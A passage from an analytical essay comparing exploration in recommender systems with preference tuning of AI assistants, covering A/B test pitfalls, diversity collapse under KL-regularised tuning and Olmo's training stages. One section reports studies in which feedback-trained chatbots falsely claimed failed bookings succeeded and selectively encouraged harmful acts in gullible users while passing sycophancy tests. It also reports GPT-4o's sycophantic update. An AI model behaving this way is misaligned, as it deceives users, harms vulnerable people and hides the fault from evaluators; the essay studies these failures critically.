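The team also corrected the training data for differences in how often the old system had shown each item. In their example, ten items are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old system showed the worst ones most often. By their formula, a model trained on this log without correction would show the best item 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst. The team fixed this by weighting each result by the new system's probability of showing the item, divided by the old system's. YouTube could not log the old probabilities because many models had produced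 the recommendations, so the team trained another model to estimate them. In a live test, the share of proposals from outside the most-proposed videos nearly tripled. People watched 0.53% more videos, with no significant change in viewing time.

The largest gain, a 0.85% increase in viewing time, came from adapting this correction to a page with many slots. The standard version keeps raising the probability of the best video until it crowds out everything else. The adapted version stops once a video is likely to appear somewhere on the page, which leaves room for others. The two versions are identical when the page has only one slot.

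The production system capped the weights at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 cut viewing time by 0.52%, possibly because a few lucky results dominated the training. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the approach by multiplying the weights for successive choices in a session. This compounds the variance problem, since five choices with a weight of 3 each have a combined weight of 243.

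### Limits on exploration

Besides restricting the pool, engineers can restrict who sees a new item. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a Google system that finds suitable users for a new item, whereas most recommenders find suitable items for a user. The system weighs predicted user satisfaction against the item's own quality. In live tests, people were more satisfied with the new content they saw, and exploration became more efficient.

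Engineers can also set guardrail measures, which must not get worse while the system learns. YouTube, for example, checked that sampling left viewing time unchanged. Netflix reserves some of its data for a simple policy such as epsilon-greedy, to test whether a complicated bandit does better. It also falls back on an unpersonalised image if the personalised one isn't available.

None of these limits fixes a poorly chosen payoff. As *Accelerated learning from recommender systems using multi-armed bandit* (2019) points out, a bandit needs a result it can observe quickly, such as a click, so it inherits the weaknesses of short-run measures. A bandit rewarded for clicks will discover clickbait faster than a system that doesn't explore. Exploration helps with missing data, but it doesn't make immediate feedback a better measure of lasting value.

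### Language models that suggest new interests

Recent systems use language models to choose what to explore. Many earlier models chose new interests based on how users had moved between interests on the same platform. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that this keeps them inside the feedback loop. In its system, a language model looks at two groups of videos that a user has engaged with and suggests a group that would be new to them. In live tests on a short-video platform with billions of users, the suggestions were more novel and of better quality than those of the production models, which included one based on LinUCB. However, a language model may tend to suggest whichever interest most commonly goes with the user's existing interests in its training text.

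*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a profile of each user, with some interests that summarise past behaviour and others that go beyond it. For each request, the system picks one interest of each kind at random and retrieves matching items. Users explored more new topics, but the exploratory items got 40.91% fewer impressions than items that matched established interests. The researchers think the later ranking models struggle to surface unfamiliar content. A service that sets its exploration budget at the retrieval stage may therefore show users much less exploratory content than its engineers intended.

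Reserving a slot lets an item bypass the ranking model. *CLEAR* (2026) describes how Meta does this on Instagram and Facebook for interests that people add to a list they can inspect and correct. When the team removed the reserved top slots, the share of content delivered on the same day for a newly added interest fell by 11.1 percentage points. This isn't exploration in the strict sense, because the user has already said what they want, and asking can be more efficient than running a series of trials. For an interest the software has guessed, a reserved slot guarantees a trial but also prevents the ranking model from blocking a bad one.

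## What exploration returned in production

The exploration in the last section's example gave up 1.6% of clicks every day. That was worthwhile only if the trials led to better recommendations later, and this benefit is much harder to measure than the lost clicks. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show neutral or even negative effects on engagement. Either exploration isn't worthwhile, or the tests can't detect its benefits.

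### Why an ordinary test misses the benefit

In an ordinary A/B test, users in the exploration group see some videos the system is unsure about and like some of them less, so their recommendations get worse right away. But the service usually trains both versions on one shared record of how each video performs, so when exploration finds a very good video, both groups start to see it.

Suppose exploration lowers clicks by 1.6% among the users who see it, and running it on half of all users finds enough good videos to raise everyone's clicks by 1%. The exploring group ends up 0.6% below its starting point and the control group 1% above, so the test shows a loss of about 1.6%. If exploring with all users found enough good videos to double the gain to 2%, total clicks would rise by 0.4%.

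*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that sharing data between bandit algorithms can reverse the result of a test comparing them. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best record so far, can settle permanently on the wrong option when it runs alone, and its regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit, because the other algorithm supplies the evidence it would otherwise lack. The test then favours the greedy algorithm, even though it would do far worse by itself.

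A test whose groups share data still picks the right winner if the losing algorithm loses because it explores too much. A poor result for exploration could therefore mean that the algorithm explores too much, or that the other group benefited from its exploration. Li, Wang and Wang suggest moving more users to the apparent winner in stages. If results for the whole service get worse, the winner was probably benefiting from the other group's exploration.

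*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports field evidence of the leak from a test on a large recommender, which assigned whole countries to a version promoting recent content. Among the control countries, those whose viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries before the test engaged more with the promoted content, although their own software had not changed. Countries with a lot of overlap may also differ in other ways, so this is better evidence that the leak exists than of how large it is.

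### Splitting users and videos together

One remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data, as YouTube's team did in the last section. That still can't show how many videos exploration helped, because every video belongs to both groups. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well, on a short-video platform with billions of users. The design works like this:

1. Assign a random share of users and the same share of videos to group A, and equal shares of each to group B.
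2. Show group A's users only group A's videos, and group B's users only group B's.
3. Explore in group A but not in group B.
4. Count how many videos in each group find an audience.

With exploration, 119.4% more videos reached 100 positive interactions within seven days, and 58.5% more reached 1,000. Over three months, with higher thresholds, the gain was about 50%. The later and higher thresholds matter most because a video that passes them has found an audience well beyond the few people who first tried it. This is strong evidence that recommenders without exploration miss many videos that people would respond well to. The gains are relative, so they don't show what fraction of all new videos reached these thresholds.

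The split also has a drawback, because each user can see only part of the catalogue. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by running identical software in every group. One group of 10% of viewers saw posts from 70% of creators, and another 10% saw posts from only 10% of creators. The second group spent 12.3% less time on new and little-known posts and finished 19.0% fewer of them. In a group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time on such posts was 29.8% lower. Most of this loss cancels out when two equally small groups are compared, as at Google. But good videos are still scarcer in both groups than on the full service, so a discovery may be worth more in the test.

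Google has since used the same kind of split to make exploration more selective. Wang and colleagues describe a system that looks for suitable users for a new video and won't show it to anyone whose predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the video's own satisfaction rate. The cutoff is about 21% for a video that has satisfied 30 of its first 100 viewers, and about 27% for one that has satisfied 300 of 1,000. With this filter the service showed 20% fewer exploratory videos, yet the number of videos it could recommend grew by 10%, and two measures of users' satisfaction rose by 50% and 40%. Much of the loss from exploration may therefore come from showing new videos to the wrong people.

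### From more videos to more satisfied users

A larger supply of successful videos benefits the people who make them, but not necessarily users. To link supply to user satisfaction, Su and colleagues removed part of the catalogue for four weeks, and the number of satisfied daily users fell. Their experiments showed that exploration increases the number of videos that find an audience and that a smaller catalogue lowers satisfaction. They infer from these results that the videos exploration adds should raise satisfaction, but they did not measure this directly.

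A similar test at Snap supports the second step but suggests the effect is small. Shen and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each viewer and replaced it with the next-best posts, so that everyone saw the same number of posts as before. Hiding 10% of the catalogue lowered viewing time by 1.18% (±0.71 points), while hiding 5% had no detectable effect.

The gain from adding videos may be smaller than the loss from removing the same number, and the gap depends partly on the size of the change. In the model that Shen and colleagues use, a viewer's enjoyment depends on the best match in the pool, and the quality of that match grows with the pool's size raised to the power 1/α. They estimate α at about 15 for viewing time. By this formula, cutting the catalogue by 10% reduces viewing time by 0.7%, and enlarging it by 10% raises viewing time by 0.6%. Cutting the catalogue by half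 reduces viewing time by 4.5%, while enlarging it by half raises viewing time by only 2.8%. The formula is an assumption fitted to a single comparison, but it illustrates why Su and colleagues caution that the link between catalogue size and satisfaction may hold only within a certain range.

The more serious doubt is whether removing random videos measures the value of adding explored ones. Random removal takes away proven favourites along with obscure clips, whereas exploration adds new videos. If people love 100 of the 1,000 videos in a catalogue, removing 100 at random loses about ten of those. If exploration adds 100 videos and people love only two of them, the removal test overstates their value about fivefold. The test could also understate it, because videos that have passed 1,000 positive interactions are already better than average, and adding 100 of those might help users more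 than removing 100 random videos hurts them. The removal test shows that users value a larger catalogue, but the value of the explored videos remains uncertain.

There may be a limit on the user's side too. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) uses "exploration saturation" for the point past which more exploration stops improving what a user gets and may reduce engagement. Filling a person's feed with unfamiliar videos might push them past that point, but a large catalogue doesn't.

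Su and colleagues also tested a more careful way to explore, the neural linear bandit. The deep network that already ranks videos turns each pairing of a user and a video into a list of numbers. A simple linear model uses those numbers to predict the response and, as in LinUCB, tracks how uncertain the prediction is. The ranker can then favour promising videos with uncertain predictions over random ones, and engineers don't have to replace the network. In a six-week test, fresh videos received more feedback and the number of topics per user rose by 1.25%, a small gain in individual diversity from a method meant mainly to learn about videos.

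### Exploring items and exploring users

Item exploration and user exploration are easy to confuse. Item exploration shows people a new item to learn who likes it, while user exploration shows a person something on a topic to learn whether she likes that topic, and the item may be famous. For the Hesse reader from earlier sections, recommending a little-known Hesse story collection would be item exploration, and recommending a bestselling travel book would be user exploration.

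Learning about the story collection helps the shop serve every other customer, including those in the control group. Learning about her taste for travel writing mostly helps her, and she stays in the same group throughout, so an ordinary test that splits users can detect much of the benefit of user exploration.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, ran such tests at Google on a commercial platform with billions of users. They tried two ways of making the candidate generator described in the last section less predictable. One, entropy regularisation, rewards the software for spreading its recommendations more evenly over the catalogue. The other multiplies the credit for a recommendation, by four in the live test, if the user responded well to it and hadn't touched its topic in the past week. A recommendation on an unfamiliar topic still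 earns no credit if the user ignores it.

| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Novelty (closer to 0 is more obscure) | Serendipity | Enjoyment in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.070 | 0.784 | −10.16 | 0.037 | (comparison group) |
| Weak entropy regularisation | 0.064 | 0.817 | −9.61 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
| Strong entropy regularisation | 0.053 | 0.861 | −9.13 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
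| Bonus for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | −10.25 | 0.044 | Significant gain |

The first four columns of figures come from logged data and the last from live users. Strong entropy regularisation and the bonus produced equally diverse recommendations, but only the bonus made people enjoy the service more. Recommendations made with the bonus were no more obscure than the standard ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that serendipity improves the long-run experience, but that more diversity or novelty alone doesn't necessarily help.

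Strong entropy regularisation may instead have failed because it was less accurate. The weak version is partly evidence against this, since it was about as accurate as the bonus and still produced no significant gain. But it was also less diverse than the bonus, so no comparison in the study holds both accuracy and diversity fixed while serendipity varies. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a few versions.

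In a six-week live test of the bonus, people returned on more days and engaged with more topics each week, and the increase in topics grew as the test went on. In a further two-week test, the team also marked which past items in each user's history had been discoveries. Casual users, those active on one to four days in two weeks, became core users more often than with the bonus alone. Two weeks is the shortest period over which the platform can define these groups, so the shift may not have lasted.

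"New interest" is also a generous label. When Chen and colleagues counted a topic as new if the user hadn't touched it for a week, 19% of logged recommendations earned the bonus, compared with 12% when they required a year. So more than a third of the discoveries under the one-week rule were topics the person had engaged with in the past year, and part of the benefit may have come from bringing back old interests that the system had stopped recommending. The kind of surprise also mattered, since rewarding unfamiliar makers instead of unfamiliar topics made no difference to enjoyment.

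### Effects on other users and on creators

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Recommender Ecosystems*, point out that an exploratory recommendation to one user may be valuable for what it reveals about other users' preferences, so it can also benefit people who never see it. They also show that choosing the best item for each person can leave people worse off even when the software already knows everyone's tastes.

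Their example has two creators and eight users. Five users prefer the first creator and three prefer the second. A creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period quits. If the software gives everyone their best match, the second creator gets three users and leaves, and those three are left with the first creator from then on. If the software instead sends the second creator one of the five users who is nearly indifferent between the two, each creator gets four users and both stay.

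Suppose each of the three gets 1.0 per period from their favourite creator and 0.4 from the other, and that the nearly indifferent user gets 0.80 from the first creator and 0.75 from the second. With the detour, that user gets 0.5 less over ten periods and the other three get 16.2 more between them. The user who loses out gets nothing in return, so a platform that does this has decided to trade one person's interests against other people's. Boutilier and colleagues argue that platforms should state such trade-offs openly.

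The example assumes that creators quit abruptly below a threshold, but real creators may cut back gradually. In the Snap experiment, creators in the 10% cell received 32.1% less viewing time on their exploratory posts than creators with a larger audience, and submitted 2.4% fewer posts. Creators in the 2% cell received 46.3% less viewing time and submitted 3.6% fewer posts. There is no abrupt drop in these figures, but they cover only weeks, and a new creator who finds no audience for a year may well stop altogether.

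### Exploration and the second premise

Su and colleagues give good evidence for the second premise of the argument from precedent, that recommenders explored too little, at least for the supply of videos. It is less certain that a larger supply makes users more satisfied, and the Snap results suggest that the gain per added video is modest. Chen and colleagues give more direct evidence, because they assigned users at random and found that they enjoyed the service more and came back more often.

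The same experiment is evidence that not all added variety helps. Spreading recommendations more evenly raised diversity and novelty without making people enjoy the service more. The version that worked tried unfamiliar topics and then reinforced only those the person responded to. The benefit came from learning what each person liked, and variety was useful mainly as a way to learn it.

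## Does preference tuning create the same gap in assistants?

The third premise of the argument from precedent is that preference-tuned assistants resemble recommenders in the relevant ways. It combines the claim that the feedback developers collect misses what users value later with the claim that tuning narrows the range of answers. Both claims could be true even if the narrowing does users no harm.

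### Raters, thumbs and return visits

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to leave a steady job and open a café. The assistant could respond with warm encouragement or with questions about savings and rent.

If a paid rater compares the two, the result resembles a star rating, because it is a deliberate judgement made soon after reading. Unlike someone rating a film, the rater can see the alternative on the screen, and a developer can instruct raters to value sound advice over charm. But the rater judges the advice without ever opening the café, whereas someone who rates a film has usually watched it.

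A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked, so it is closer to a click or a like. The user is rating a single answer, with no other answer to compare it to, and does so long before finding out whether the advice was good.

Return visits have the same weakness as a measure for assistants as for recommender systems, because people come back out of habit as well as for value. They are also weaker evidence about an assistant's individual answers. Someone who uses the assistant for spreadsheets every day will probably return regardless of what it said about the café. A person who had only one question may have no reason to return once the assistant has fully answered it.

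### Conversation length and retention at Chai

These signals can disagree in practice. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on what the app's users did instead of on paid raters' choices. One model predicted whether the user would send another message, a second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third predicted both. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the reward model picked the one to send. Each version ran for 30 days with its own group of new users, and another group had no reward model.

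| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

An engineer who went by conversation length would have chosen the first version, which did worst on retention. Recommender engineers found the same gap between engagement and retention. Still, all three versions raised retention, so the immediate signals were useful but imprecise.

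Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to pick out four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.24%, with a margin of error of 2.47 points. Models trained to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened them by about 9%.

The paper is a rough draft in which some results still appear as "X", and its chatbots were small and built for entertainment. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper about the company's chatbots, moved away from retention as the main measure, arguing that it may not match what really matters. It defined engagement as the average time each visiting user spends, the measure many recommender researchers had learned to distrust.

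### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training assistants directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They point out that deploying a system, collecting users' reactions and retraining on them is also the standard way to train recommenders. They used other language models in place of real users and retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant from Meta, on the simulated feedback over several rounds.

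In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Simulated users tended to give poor feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so training taught it to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, people told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs or violence, and it learned to encourage them because they gave better feedback when it did.

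The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful replies. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. Average satisfaction can rise in such a case, so tracking only the average would show an improvement. Standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, often rated the retrained models no worse than the original.

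Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. Their experiments show what training on this kind of feedback can do, but not how common such feedback is.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

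OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's offline evaluations before the launch generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response, a decision it later described as the wrong call. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

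Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report, adds that the share of people who returned daily or weekly had by then become an important measure at OpenAI. One candidate update, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B tests, and users preferred its responses. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the same report as saying that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and that the company overruled them.

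In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Recommender engineers make the same complaint about clicks. The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead an assistant's developers, but weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

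A longer A/B test might not have caught the fault either. Futurism's *What Obsession?* reports that when OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some of its heaviest users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. The version they wanted back was the one that remained after the rollback, which Futurism still calls uniquely sycophantic. If people grow attached to a model that flatters them, a test that measures return visits may favor that model.

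Lasting harm is harder to establish. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* cites a New York Times count of nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also began receiving worrying emails in March, before the April update.

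### What OpenAI measures

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also said that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. When it announced plans to test adverts in January 2026, it went further in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." AFP, in a report published on SpaceDaily, took this as a reference to Meta, TikTok and YouTube.

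OpenAI wrote in August that it does pay attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. In October 2025, according to the report that Slashdot quotes, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In early 2026, OpenAI announced record numbers of daily and weekly users in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.

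OpenAI therefore watches the same measure that recommender companies came to prefer over clicks. But the October memo describes a safer model that was less appealing, and in that case a target for daily users could conflict with users' welfare.

### How a small majority becomes near unanimity

Better feedback alone would not keep an assistant's answers varied, because standard tuning makes a model almost always give the answer that raters only modestly prefer. Suppose a prompt has two acceptable answers, A and B. The starting model gives each half the time, and 60% of raters prefer A. After standard tuning, the model would give A almost every time.

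Developers usually convert choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of preferring A depend on how much higher its reward is:

reward(A) − reward(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

They then train the assistant to maximise:

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and the regularisation weight β sets the size of the penalty for moving. If the tuned model gives A with probability a, the divergence is:

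a × ln(a / 0.5) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) / 0.5)

Raising a slightly adds 0.405 of reward per unit and adds β × ln(a / (1 − a)) of penalty. The best value of a is where the two are equal, which gives:

a / (1 − a) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time, in line with the raters. With β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time.

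| Raters who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version, in which the starting model's odds multiply the raters' odds. Their proof covers both training with a separate reward model and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs of answers directly. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, a 51% majority, which might be an accident of who did the rating, is enough to nearly eliminate the other answer.

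The starting model's probabilities matter too. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note that when two answers earn the same reward, tuning doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the starting model gives one good village name 95% of the time and an equally good one 5% of the time, the tuned model will do the same, whatever β is. They conclude that the loss of variety, called mode collapse, results from training that correctly reaches the developers' goal, not from a fault in the training method.

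Researchers disagree about which part of that goal to blame. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead traces the pressure towards a single answer to maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. The formula supports the second account, since the model would give A every time if β were zero. This is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' more specific complaint, which is that β controls two effects of the penalty at once. The penalty rewards a spread of answers, but it also discourages answers that are unlikely under the starting model. A developer who raises β to keep variety therefore also keeps more of the starting model's faults.

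Whether amplification is bad depends on why the raters disagreed. If 60% prefer a story set by the sea and 40% prefer one set in the mountains, an assistant that writes about the sea 98% of the time largely ignores a legitimate taste. If the question has a right answer and each rater spots it only 60% of the time, 98% is an improvement, just as a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, the dataset they used, and say that much of it is thought to be random noise. The amplification works the same way in both cases, and the training data usually don't record which one applies.

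### Where Olmo lost its variety

The derivation describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the diversity of answers from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 kinds of task and computed the mean pairwise distance between the answers, as in the bookshop example, with distances based on meaning.

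Most Olmo models go through three more training stages after the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. DPO then tunes it on preferences. The final stage rewards answers that software can confirm are correct, such as a sum. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly.

| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Checkable rewards | Diversity left, compared with the base model |
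|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (checkable rewards only) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Both main versions lost about two thirds of their variety. Most of Think's loss came before any preference tuning, when it imitated about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models. Instruct's developers started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained it to imitate examples from a broader set of sources. Instruct recovered some variety at that stage and had more than Think, then lost 23 points to DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine at which stage models lose variety.

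This weakens the parallel with recommenders. The parallel treats a rater's choice like a click, but in Think those choices account for a small fraction of the narrowing. The models that wrote the examples had themselves been tuned, so some of the narrowness may be inherited from them. Even so, a developer could collect perfect preferences and still get a narrow assistant.

Think's last stage also departed far from the formula. It had no KL penalty, which would mean complete collapse if training reached its ideal end point, but variety rose slightly. This may be partly because the model had little variety left to lose when the stage began.

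Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On a set of simple programming tasks, only 38% of the narrowing remained among correct answers, so most of it came from removing wrong ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained among answers that did what the user had asked.

Creative writing has no wrong answers to remove in this way. On a measure that counts near-duplicates together, the base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the tuned models' stories amounted to about 2.6. The tuned models' stories were more alike even though their wording was more varied. Yet another language model, comparing single stories, preferred the tuned models' work to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Slocum and colleagues asked their own DPO-tuned model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, and both of the samples they print are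 about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father.

### Whether sameness costs users anything

A reader who asks for one story gets a better one from the tuned model, at least according to the judge in that test. The argument from recommender systems needs evidence that losing the other stories eventually matters to someone.

The GPT-4o episode doesn't show that assistants need more varied answers. Sycophancy is a failure of quality, and an assistant that flattered people in many different ways would have been just as bad. OpenAI responded by restoring an earlier version and adding tests for sycophancy. It came closest to discussing variety in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". That is a reason to let people adjust the assistant, but OpenAI didn't claim that varied answers would have stopped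 the flattery.

Amplification connects the two problems. If 55% of raters prefer the flattering answer, a model tuned at β = 0.1 will flatter 88% of the time. Raising β to 1 would preserve variety and reduce flattery to 55%. But if better instructions led 55% of raters to prefer the honest answer, tuning at β = 0.1 would cut flattery to 12%. In this example, correcting the signal reduces flattery far more than preserving variety does, because amplification then favors the honest answer.

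The best evidence that variety is useful comes from problems that take many attempts. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that only coordinate methods will solve, while 60% of the preferred examples use another approach. By the formula with β = 0.1, a model that was equally likely to use either approach before tuning would use coordinates 1.7% of the time afterward, so it would try them at least once in ten attempts only 16% of the time. A model that matched the 60/40 split would do so 99% of the time.

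Their experiments with small models on school mathematics fit this reasoning. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest group of problems from one dataset, a version trained to keep more variety beat it by 10% when each model had 128 attempts per problem. This helps people or software that can generate many answers and recognise the right one. Extra attempts also helped Chai's chatbot. Conversations grew about 7% longer when its reward model chose among eight candidate replies instead of four. The researchers did not change how much the candidates differed, though.

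A narrow default would matter less if people could always get a different answer by asking for one. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models, including GPT-4.1 mini, to favour one side of everyday disagreements over values, such as whether to put individual choice or the group first. As training went on, the models increasingly took that side by default, even on topics absent from the training. They also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to, and in most of these failures they could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the requested view.

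When a user asks for the minority view and gets the majority one, a rating of that single answer would be unlikely to reveal the loss. But the study involved no users, and its training was deliberately one-sided. The researchers say it isn't meant to represent deployed assistants, whose developers combine many aims. Further training on recognition alone also restored much of the lost ability without shifting the default much, so the lost ability and the shifted default may be separable problems.

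OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after joining ChatGPT, people send 50% more messages a day than when they signed up and have tried twice as many kinds of task. These figures give no sign that sameness is driving people away, but without a comparison group using a more varied assistant, they can't show whether people would have used that one more.

None of these studies made an assistant's answers more varied without changing the quality of each answer, then tracked whether people came back. Pinterest did something close to this for recommendations when it removed the diversity component from some users' feeds. A developer could tune two versions of an assistant on the same preferences with different settings for variety, check with blind raters that single answers were equally good, and assign users to one or the other for several months. Besides tracking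 return visits, the developer would have to ask users whether the help had been useful, since the GPT-4o protests suggest that attachment is a poor guide to usefulness. The test would still miss any harm that arises only because millions of people receive similar answers, since no single user would notice it.

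## Differences between recommending items and generating one answer

A recommender picks several existing items for someone who often hasn't asked for anything in particular, while an assistant writes one answer to a question someone asked. Six differences between them could make experience with recommenders a poor guide to assistants, even if preference tuning does make assistants' answers less varied.

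### One answer instead of a slate

Unlike a varied slate, one answer usually can't cover several things a user might want. This weakens the fourth premise of the argument from precedent, that the remedies transfer to assistants, because MMR and the greedy DPP return the most relevant item when there is only one slot.

However, an answer can contain a list of options or begin with a question. In the earlier example, where a user wanted topic X with probability 0.6 and topic Y with probability 0.4, the best single item succeeded 30% of the time. If the software first asks which topic the user wants, its single item succeeds 50% of the time, as often as the mixed pair did. But the user has to take an extra turn and be able to say what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) recommends both clarifying questions and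 lists of options. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives an example in which a list is the better answer. Someone who asks who was president of the United States in 2025 should hear about both Joe Biden, who served until 20 January, and Donald Trump.

Some models already answer with lists. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 132 offered several metaphors, and most of these came from five of the models. Most of the variety came from these lists. The full set of answers was as varied as 6.2 equally common comparisons, while the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor were as varied as 1.9.

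A list helps when choosing is quick. Someone who wants a finished wedding speech doesn't want to read five, so the objection still largely holds in that case. Lists also add little to aggregate diversity if everyone receives the same list and takes the first suggestion.

### No catalogue and no creators

Exploration on a video platform finds good videos that people have already uploaded, and the audience it gives them affects whether their makers upload more. An assistant writes each answer when asked, so it has no stock of existing answers to search and no outside makers to encourage. Much of the evidence for exploration in production systems, such as the number of new videos that found an audience, therefore has no direct counterpart for assistants. This also counts against the fourth premise.

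Answers are also harder to reuse. If a video satisfies its first hundred viewers, a recommender can show it to a million more, but advice about one person's rent and savings suits hardly anyone else, so an assistant's developer can learn only which kinds of answer people prefer.

Narrow output can also limit what a model learns from human ratings. If a model almost always sets its stories by the sea, raters will rarely see a mountain story that they might have preferred, and the next round of training will have little evidence about mountain stories. Exploration addresses the same missing-data problem in recommenders, and the problem doesn't depend on creators. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a related feedback loop in recommenders built on the same kind of network as language models. When users increasingly follow such a system's suggestions and the platform retrains on the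 resulting records, recommendations can concentrate over time, and niche products can disappear first. This result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate how fast it happens on a real service.

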